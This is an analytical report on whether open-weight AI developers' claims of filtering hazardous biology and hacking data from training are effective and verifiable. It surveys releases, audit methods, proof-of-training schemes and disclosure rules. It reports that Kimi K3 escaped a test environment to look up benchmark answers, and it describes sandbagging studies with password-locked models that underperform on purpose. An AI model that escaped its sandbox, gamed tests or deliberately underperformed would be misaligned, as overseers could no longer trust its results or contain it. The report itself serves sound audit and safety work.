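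The biology attack tested two weaknesses of filtering together by giving the model both further training and outside documents, a combination that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could not withstand. The attack should therefore have shown whether OpenAI's filter had removed anything important that an attacker couldn't easily put back. If it had, the fine-tuned model should have done poorly. Once a developer has run a good worst-case test, a record of filtering adds little, except as a reason to think that later attackers with better data would also have a hard time.

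The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both subjects. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the available biological capability, but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

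This is stronger evidence about the release than the filtering statement, but a model can be worse than o3 and still be very capable, since o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anyone attacking gpt-oss today also has better tools and data than OpenAI's researchers, who attacked it with what was available in August 2025.

Thinking Machines Lab used a similar approach for Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in July 2026. It tested the models internally for knowledge of weapons and hacking and the ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which covered CBRN and cybersecurity. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to elicit the models' most harmful capabilities. Both models scored similarly to other open-weight models on the internal tests, and the company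 concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

The company is interested in whether filtering could reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". In its post, it also proposes releasing models in stages, starting with monitored access through the developer's servers or access for vetted defenders. Each stage would produce evidence about whether to go further. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and servers for less than two weeks before it published the weights, which left little time to gather such evidence.

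Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists pretraining data filtering first among its safety measures, but Reflection argues for release by comparing Beam with other open models. It rates the model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. A Limited rating means the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and doesn't materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. Reflection also had outside firms test the model before release, including one test of its cyber abilities.

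| Release | What the developer says about hazardous data | Reported effect of the removal | Main case for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Filtered CBRN material and halved several biology datasets | No matched comparison | Even after malicious fine-tuning, it stayed below o3 and close to other open models |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Data curation is an open research question | — | Tests found no material risk beyond existing open models |
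| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | Removed security data from mid-training and security tasks from reinforcement learning | From 90.5% to 81.0% on an in-house exploit test | It stays behind closed models that are at least three months old |
| Beam, November 2026 | Filtered "harmful content", described as personal data and sexual or similar material | None given | No material increase in threats compared with similar open models |

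OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection all include existing open-weight models in their comparison. That baseline rises with every release, and K3.1 Pro has now raised it for hacking. Moonshot's rule has a similar weakness, because the closed models it follows also keep improving. Neither rule sets a level of capability at which a model would be too dangerous to release openly.

### How much detail they gave

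O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers who reported filtering had not described the method, the amount of data removed or a precise measure of the effect. A year later this is still mostly true of these releases.

Moonshot has supplied the last of the three, a before-and-after score. This is more useful than a general assurance because it shows how modest the effect was. But Maier notes that the launch post gives no information about the training data. Readers can't tell how many documents Moonshot removed, how it decided that a document was about security, or what it did with ordinary programming text that discusses a bug. Each of these could explain why the released model still solves most of the tasks. The filter might have missed many documents, or it might have caught nearly all of them and the model learned the skill from ordinary code.

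If security documents got through the filter, Moonshot could use a better one next time. But if general programming skill is enough to write exploits, a better filter will make little difference unless the company is willing to make the model worse at programming, which is what most people want it for. Casper and colleagues had doubts about filtering in cybersecurity for this reason. Testing versions of the model trained with progressively more security data removed would help show which explanation is right, because the score should keep falling if the remaining documents are the problem.

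OpenAI gave some information about its filtering method and the amount of data filtered, but no measurement of how the filtering affected gpt-oss. Reflection gave neither amounts nor effects for Beam's filter. It describes its safety filtering as part of preparing the pretraining data, but Beam's mid-training data includes a category for science and "other niche knowledge", which would also need checking if the aim were to keep specialised hazards out.

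The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open were more specific, but they could remove sequences by the name of the organism. Anthropic published its classifiers, thresholds and results for text, but as research on a medium-sized model, not to support an open release. The available examples show that a developer could report most of these details without giving attackers anything useful.

### Do companies treat filtering as enough?

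In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that he worried companies were treating data filtering as a robust solution. He thought one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", or making a product look safer than it is. He wrote that filtering had a weak effect on the company's private benchmark and that the headlines left this out.

Others doubted that the problem existed. One reader had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked which companies O'Brien meant. Another argued that the claims hardly matter, because companies that use filtering as marketing tend to keep their best models closed and release much weaker ones under the same name. This reader expected the K3.1 Pro weights to be one of these weaker models. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's result, in which the model it describes as open-weight matched the best closed models from five months earlier.

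The sceptics have the better case on what companies have said. None of the four developers offers filtering as a sufficient reason for release. Thinking Machines Lab calls filtering unproven, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss as though an attacker could get past the filtering. Moonshot itself published the 81% figure, acknowledged that the model outperformed its predecessor, and claimed only that removing the data had reduced the model's offensive performance.

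But an accurate claim can still mislead people. AsiaOne reported in its headline that Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability. The new model solved more than twice as many of the tasks as the old one, and "curbs" is true only in comparison with a version that the public never received. The article gives both scores further down, along with the improvement over K3, but many people will have read only the headline.

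O'Brien also complained that open-weight developers have only begun to invest in filtering, the simplest approach, and have neglected research on more robust safeguards. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, Reflection's safety work consisted of the pretraining filter and safety-focused post-training. The company reports that Beam declines or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are for the unmodified model. People routinely remove safety training from open-weight models, and Beam's filter was not designed to remove the knowledge they could then use.

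Developers also have reasons to publicise a removal that are unrelated to how well it worked. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. According to AsiaOne, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that help find software flaws a week before the K3.1 Pro launch. There is no evidence that either event led Moonshot to remove the data. But if regulators or customers start to reward filtering claims, careless developers will have as much reason to make them as careful ones, and the claims will become less informative.

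## Whether outsiders can check a filtering claim

Outsiders who want to check Moonshot's filtering claim can download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, but not the training data, the filter or the version the company trained without removing the hazardous data. As with most open-weight releases, the model itself is their only evidence of what the developer trained it on.

### Reading the corpus

Outsiders can check a filtering claim most directly by searching the training data, but only if the developer publishes it. O'Brien and colleagues published the pretraining and mid-training mixes for their models. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes even more for its OLMo models, including the training recipe and the random seed that fixes the order of the data.

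Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents that AI2 had not used to train OLMo 2. They searched all 13 components of its pretraining and mid-training data, about 9 trillion bytes, for passages of 40 or more words that matched their candidate documents, and found matches for 156 candidates. An auditor could search for hazardous papers in the same way, which would find copies but could miss summaries, translations and short quotations.

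A classifier could find some of those too. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost around $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. For a similar sum, an auditor could run a different filter over the same corpus to look for documents the first one missed. Filtering a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cost about 27 times as much, or roughly $310,000, which a government institute could afford.

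Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, because competitors could copy it and copyright holders could sue over it. Publication can also point attackers to hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues kept the documents they removed private, but a developer that filters a public collection and publishes what remains can reveal the removed documents by accident, because anyone can compare the two versions. Letting a few trusted inspectors read the removed text, without publishing any data, avoids this problem.

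Publishing a clean corpus doesn't prove that the developer trained the model only on that corpus. For OLMo 2, outsiders can test this by repeating part of the training. Banaei and colleagues started from a published checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) and reran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage with a few documents changed. Few other developers publish enough for outsiders to do this.

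### What a low score can mean

Anyone with enough hardware can test published weights. But a low score on a hazardous subject could come from filtering, suppressed knowledge, deliberate underperformance or an unrelated weakness.

Kimi K3's hacking scores show how hard it is to choose between these explanations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports results from ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading US models. It never gained full control of the target, while the US models did on 20 of the 41 tasks.

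The Decoder suggests that these scores result from distillation, though someone who saw only the scores might credit a filter. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's safeguards would have filtered part of K3's training data. The scores are weak evidence for the accusation, because they also fit a model that is some months behind.

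Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, can be very hard to detect. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team fine-tune five models. Two scored badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had been given odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse investigators. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly and mistook all three honest models for sandbaggers.

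The sandbagging models were harder to catch when the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model. A dishonest developer could similarly make an unfiltered model look filtered by training it to imitate a small model that lacks the hazardous knowledge.

The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

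A large jump in test scores after light training would be good evidence that the model already had the knowledge, but a small one could come from learning the test format. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

### How quickly a model relearns

A model usually relearns suppressed knowledge faster than it learns a new subject. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with two models of 100 million parameters. They trained one on English and Korean and the other only on English, as if a perfect filter had removed all Korean from its data. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically in both languages, so an ordinary test of their answers could not have distinguished them. But when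 the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

An auditor can also fine-tune a model on harmless text, which can't teach it the hazardous subject. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small independent project, fine-tuned six versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. Other researchers had tried to remove these versions' biology knowledge by unlearning. The score of the version unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 69.5% on WMDP-Bio, close to the original model's 73.2%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models gained nothing on the hazardous subject from fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

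The test can also fail to detect unlearning. A version unlearned with another method, IDK-AP, rose only from 35.2% to 40.4%, although the original Llama model had known the subject just as well. An auditor who relied on mathematics problems might have mistaken it for a filtered model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on text with a sentence structure similar to the forgotten material revived that material more than training on text about the same topic. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, worked faster than updating the whole model. A careful auditor would try several kinds of text and both training methods.

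To judge whether a model is relearning a subject slowly, an auditor needs a similar model that never learned it. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), researchers trained speech models on German, switched them to another language, and later trained them on German again. These models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no earlier exposure to German. If hazardous text from early in pretraining has a similarly small effect on relearning speed, an auditor would probably miss it without an almost identical model for comparison, which usually only the developer could train.

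Slow relearning also doesn't show how the knowledge came to be missing. Lee and colleagues took models that had unlearned a subject and trained new networks from scratch to imitate them. Some of these new networks relearned the subject almost as slowly as filtered models. The researchers also developed a method that takes less compute, in which they damage the unlearned model's weights and then train it to imitate its undamaged self:

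damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.

Here β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, the weights stay the same, and when it is 1, only noise is left. The method at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did on small language and arithmetic tasks. It used 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

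A developer could therefore pass a relearning test without having filtered anything. This may not matter for assessing the risk of release, since the knowledge would be about as hard to restore either way, but it matters for checking whether the developer's account is true. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments used models of up to 500 million parameters and only 500 fine-tuning steps, so the similarity may not hold for larger models or longer attacks.

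### Traces inside the model

Fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware, so a test that only runs the model would be useful. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' answers or internal activity to detect which models had undergone unlearning. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate even when the questions had nothing to do with the removed subject, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

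A trace of unlearning would not disprove a filtering claim, because a developer might both filter its data and apply unlearning. But it would give reason to doubt that filtering explains the low score. The absence of a trace would be weaker evidence, since the developer might have used an unlearning method that the classifier was not trained on.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for knowledge instead of signs of unlearning. They give a model a question that names something, then the same question with the name removed, and measure how its internal activity changes. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents a question inside the model, the change is

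Δ*v* = *h*(question with the name) − *h*(question without it).

Δ*v* points in a similar direction across many questions when the model knows the subject, and in scattered directions when it doesn't. The method separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about invented authors in all ten models tested.

That contrast was easy because few subjects appear in training data as often as Harry Potter, and an invented author doesn't appear at all. A filtered model may know a little about a real subject. Peleg and colleagues write that the ideal comparison, a model trained from scratch without the subject, would be prohibitively expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' public models come close to this for hazardous biology, so they would be a good test of the method. Another difficulty is that in models that had undergone unlearning, Peleg and colleagues' measures correlated with how easily attacks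 recovered the knowledge, but the direction of the correlation depended on the attack.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. It relies on the tendency of models to assign higher probability to text from their training data. Some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the better methods compare the model with a reference model that did not have the document in its training data:

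score = average log-probability per token under the model − the same average under the reference.

Many earlier tests of these methods were misleading because researchers often used older documents as the examples from the training data and newer ones as the examples from outside it. A method could succeed just by recognising the newer documents. Banaei and colleagues avoided this when they reran OLMo 2's mid-training. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. As a reference, they used AI2's original run, which had the same data in the same order apart from these changes.

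When the researchers added a document that was new to the model once, training made each of its tokens only about 2% more probable on average, relative to a paired document that was left out. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the left-out documents, the method detected 3.8% of the added ones, and a refined score detected 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each source, such as Wikipedia, raised these rates to 16.5% and 31.4%. All these results required an almost ideal reference model, which no real auditor would have. Methods without a reference model did little better than chance.

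Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 hazardous papers, 500 of which got past a developer's filter. At the 3.8% detection rate, the auditor would correctly flag 19 of the 500 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 9,500, so only one in six flagged papers would have gotten past the filter.

Testing many documents together works much better because random variation averages out. With the same reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a whole collection was in the training data, at the usual 5% significance level. They needed 14 with a reference trained on the original data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before mid-training.

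These figures assume that the developer trained on every document in the collection. A filter that works reasonably well lets only a fraction *f* through, which shrinks the average effect by the same fraction. If the random variation stays about the same, the number of pairs needed grows to roughly

pairs needed = pairs for a whole collection / *f*².

If a filter misses 5% of hazardous documents, an auditor would need 400 times as many pairs: 5,200 instead of 13, or 34,800 instead of 87. The larger number exceeds the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology set. The auditor would also need to pair each paper with a similar one that wasn't in the training data. Papers published after the developer collected its data are the easiest to confirm as absent, but using them brings back the bias from comparing old documents with new ones.

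Training on some documents can also improve a model's predictions on related documents that were never in its training data. In the OLMo 2 experiment, adding arXiv papers made related papers that were not added about 4% more probable per token. Adding a paper itself made it only another 2% more probable. This spillover complicates copyright cases, but it could help an auditor of a filter, who cares more about whether the developer trained on the subject than about any single paper. The auditor would have difficulty ruling out ordinary biology papers as the cause of the improvement.

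Repetition makes detection easier. When Banaei and colleagues added papers several times, the method detected most of them once each had appeared four to eight times. The evidence also persisted through AI2's full post-training recipe, which left 89% of the average effect. All these results come from one model with a billion parameters.

Membership inference may be more useful for checking later training stages. The 2025 review *Beyond Data Privacy* reports that it works much better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data. Outsiders may also have a better reference model for these stages. For example, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, whose weights are also public, so an auditor could use K3 as the reference when looking for security documents in K3.1 Pro's later training data.

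Even a perfect method for detecting whether a text was in the training data would not show whether the hazardous information in that text had been filtered out. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with text inside it, and that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original. A developer could remove every paper on a list and still train on articles that explain the same findings.

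### Proof of training data

Instead of inferring the data from the finished model, a verifier could check records from the training itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to do this. It uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change completely if anyone alters the file. The main steps are:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into a random seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
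2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, training code and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed, checks that the checkpoints fit the declared data, and reruns a few segments of the training.

The seed makes it hard to substitute a cleaner dataset later, because changing even one document would change the seed and therefore the data order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

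To check that match, the verifier uses a temporary effect of training. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For a document *d* and checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues measure the effect as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on documents held out of training − loss on *d*.

The model's memorization of a document should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have trained on it. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, and rerunning segments of training would add to that.

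The main worry with a filtering claim is that the developer secretly trained on additional documents. The memorisation test can't detect these by itself, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Rerunning a training segment can reveal them, since the declared data alone won't reproduce the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model. When they added 5% undeclared computer code to one of its 18 training segments, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and rerunning the segment exposed the addition.

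Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest addition to a few segments. Such an addition could be enough to teach a model hazardous biology. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models contain about 150 million tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model on 550 billion tokens, as they did, and saves 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. If the developer put all the papers in one segment between checkpoints, they would make up 2.7% of it, about half the smallest share that Choi and colleagues tested. A verifier who reran three segments at random would have a 3% chance of choosing that one. If the developer spread the papers across all the segments, they would make up 0.03% of each, and small differences between computer chips might hide their effect.

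Unlike a general verifier, an auditor of a filter knows what subject to look for. The auditor could measure every checkpoint's loss on a private set of hazardous papers and look for sudden drops. This should be more sensitive than testing only the finished model, because the effect of training documents can fade. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents used early in mid-training kept only about 21% of their peak effect by the end.

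Later proposals address some of the practical problems. Developers don't want to hand over their data and weights, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes giving the verifier only hashes and running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The training code also needs inspection because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes, a developer could write code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the training data. A rerun would then reproduce the checkpoint without any real training.

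*PoTS* (2025) describes a check that an auditor can make during training instead of afterwards. The check is designed to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), including ones that affect up to 10% of the data. A few leaked biology papers would make up a far smaller share of the data.

Another approach is to monitor the computers used for training. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a data centre that kept verifiable records of nearly all its work could support the claim that no significant unreported training happened there. Such records would make it harder to hide a separate training run, but someone would still have to examine the data used in the reported runs.

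Signed records are much easier to produce. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that list the datasets, code and settings used in training and tie them to the hash of the released model file. A user can confirm that a statement applies to the file they downloaded and that nobody has altered the statement. A developer can still sign a false statement, but it can't quietly change its account later.

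Cryptography could in principle prove the whole training process without revealing the data, but this is far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 131,000 steps of O'Brien and colleagues' training would take almost four years, and their model is much larger, so each step would take longer to prove.

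Liang and colleagues propose proving only a model's test results. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer proves the score without revealing the weights. Committing first prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the questions. The method could support a safety test before release, but once the weights are public, anyone can run the test directly. The proof does not establish what the training data contained, before or after release.

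### Later stages and text from other models

A training record has to cover the model's whole history. If a developer starts with another company's open weights, the developer's own record can't show what the first company trained them on. The same applies to successive models from one company, so a full check of K3.1 Pro would also need records for K3.

Choi and colleagues' method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training, so the developer can't hash it in advance. Moonshot removed security tasks from its reinforcement learning stage, so a proof of training data could not fully verify the company's claim. A verifier could still compare the last checkpoint in the record with the public weights. This would reveal whether the record left out a training stage, but not what data that stage used.

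A verifier can hash text written by other models and search it for hazardous material like any other text, but the hash doesn't show which model wrote it. Some kinds of distillation also train a model on more than text. Lee and colleagues trained their new networks on the probabilities that an existing model gave to every possible next token. A text filter doesn't examine these probabilities, so an auditor would also need to know which model supplied them and what knowledge it contained.

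### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Developers must complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they put a model on the EU market. It covers the types, amount and sources of the data, including text generated by other models, and how the developer removed illegal content. Virology papers are normally legal, so a developer could complete the form without mentioning a filter for weapons-related data.

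The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The law firm BCLP's guide, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists filtering and cleaning training data among the code's examples of suitable safeguards, but a company that signs the code can choose others.

Signatories also have to send the EU's AI Office a safety report before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report should document the company's safeguards and any external evaluations. The AI Office could therefore learn much more about a filter than the public does. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but a company can go without them if its model is "similarly safe"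 to one that already complies or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must state whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why. A developer could probably meet that requirement with one sentence about removing harmful material.

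None of these rules requires a developer to filter out weapons knowledge, or to publish an error rate if it does. They can still be useful, because a false statement in a legally required document may have consequences that one in a launch post doesn't.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors who work inside a company could inspect data that it won't publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for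 publication to be delayed.

If an assessment covers training data, assessors could read samples of removed and retained documents, run their own classifier over the corpus and check the data for each training stage. They could also repeat a company's unpublished comparison of filtered and unfiltered models, such as Moonshot's, and report the results without releasing any hazardous text. To confirm they had seen the real training data, they could combine this work with the checks Choi and colleagues propose.

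The assessors would still depend on the company to show them every relevant dataset. These agreements also cover few of the releases where filtering matters most, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable models closed and none of the agreements covers Moonshot or Reflection.

The table compares what each kind of check could establish about a filtering claim.

| Check | What it needs | What it could confirm | What it could not confirm |
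|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the corpus | The full training data | That hazardous documents remain, or that a given search found none | That the developer used only this data |
| Testing the model | Weights and good test questions | How well the model performs on those questions | Why it scores badly |
| Relearning tests | Weights, fine-tuning compute and a similar model for comparison | That the model has suppressed knowledge, if it recovers quickly | That filtering caused the gap, if it recovers slowly |
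| Looking for internal traces | Weights or outputs, and examples from other models | Signs of some kinds of unlearning | That the developer did not filter, or that no unlearning took place |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, candidate documents, similar documents from outside the training data and a close reference model | That the developer probably trained on a collection of documents | That a particular document, or a small share of a collection, was absent |
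| Proof of training data | Data, code, checkpoints and compute to rerun segments | That the declared data accounts for most of the training | That there were no small additions, or what reinforcement learning taught the model |
| Legal disclosure | A developer covered by the law | What the developer officially says it did | That the statement is true or the filter worked |
| Embedded assessors | Access to data, staff and internal tests | The filter's error rates and its effect on the model | Anything outside their scope or in data the company hid |
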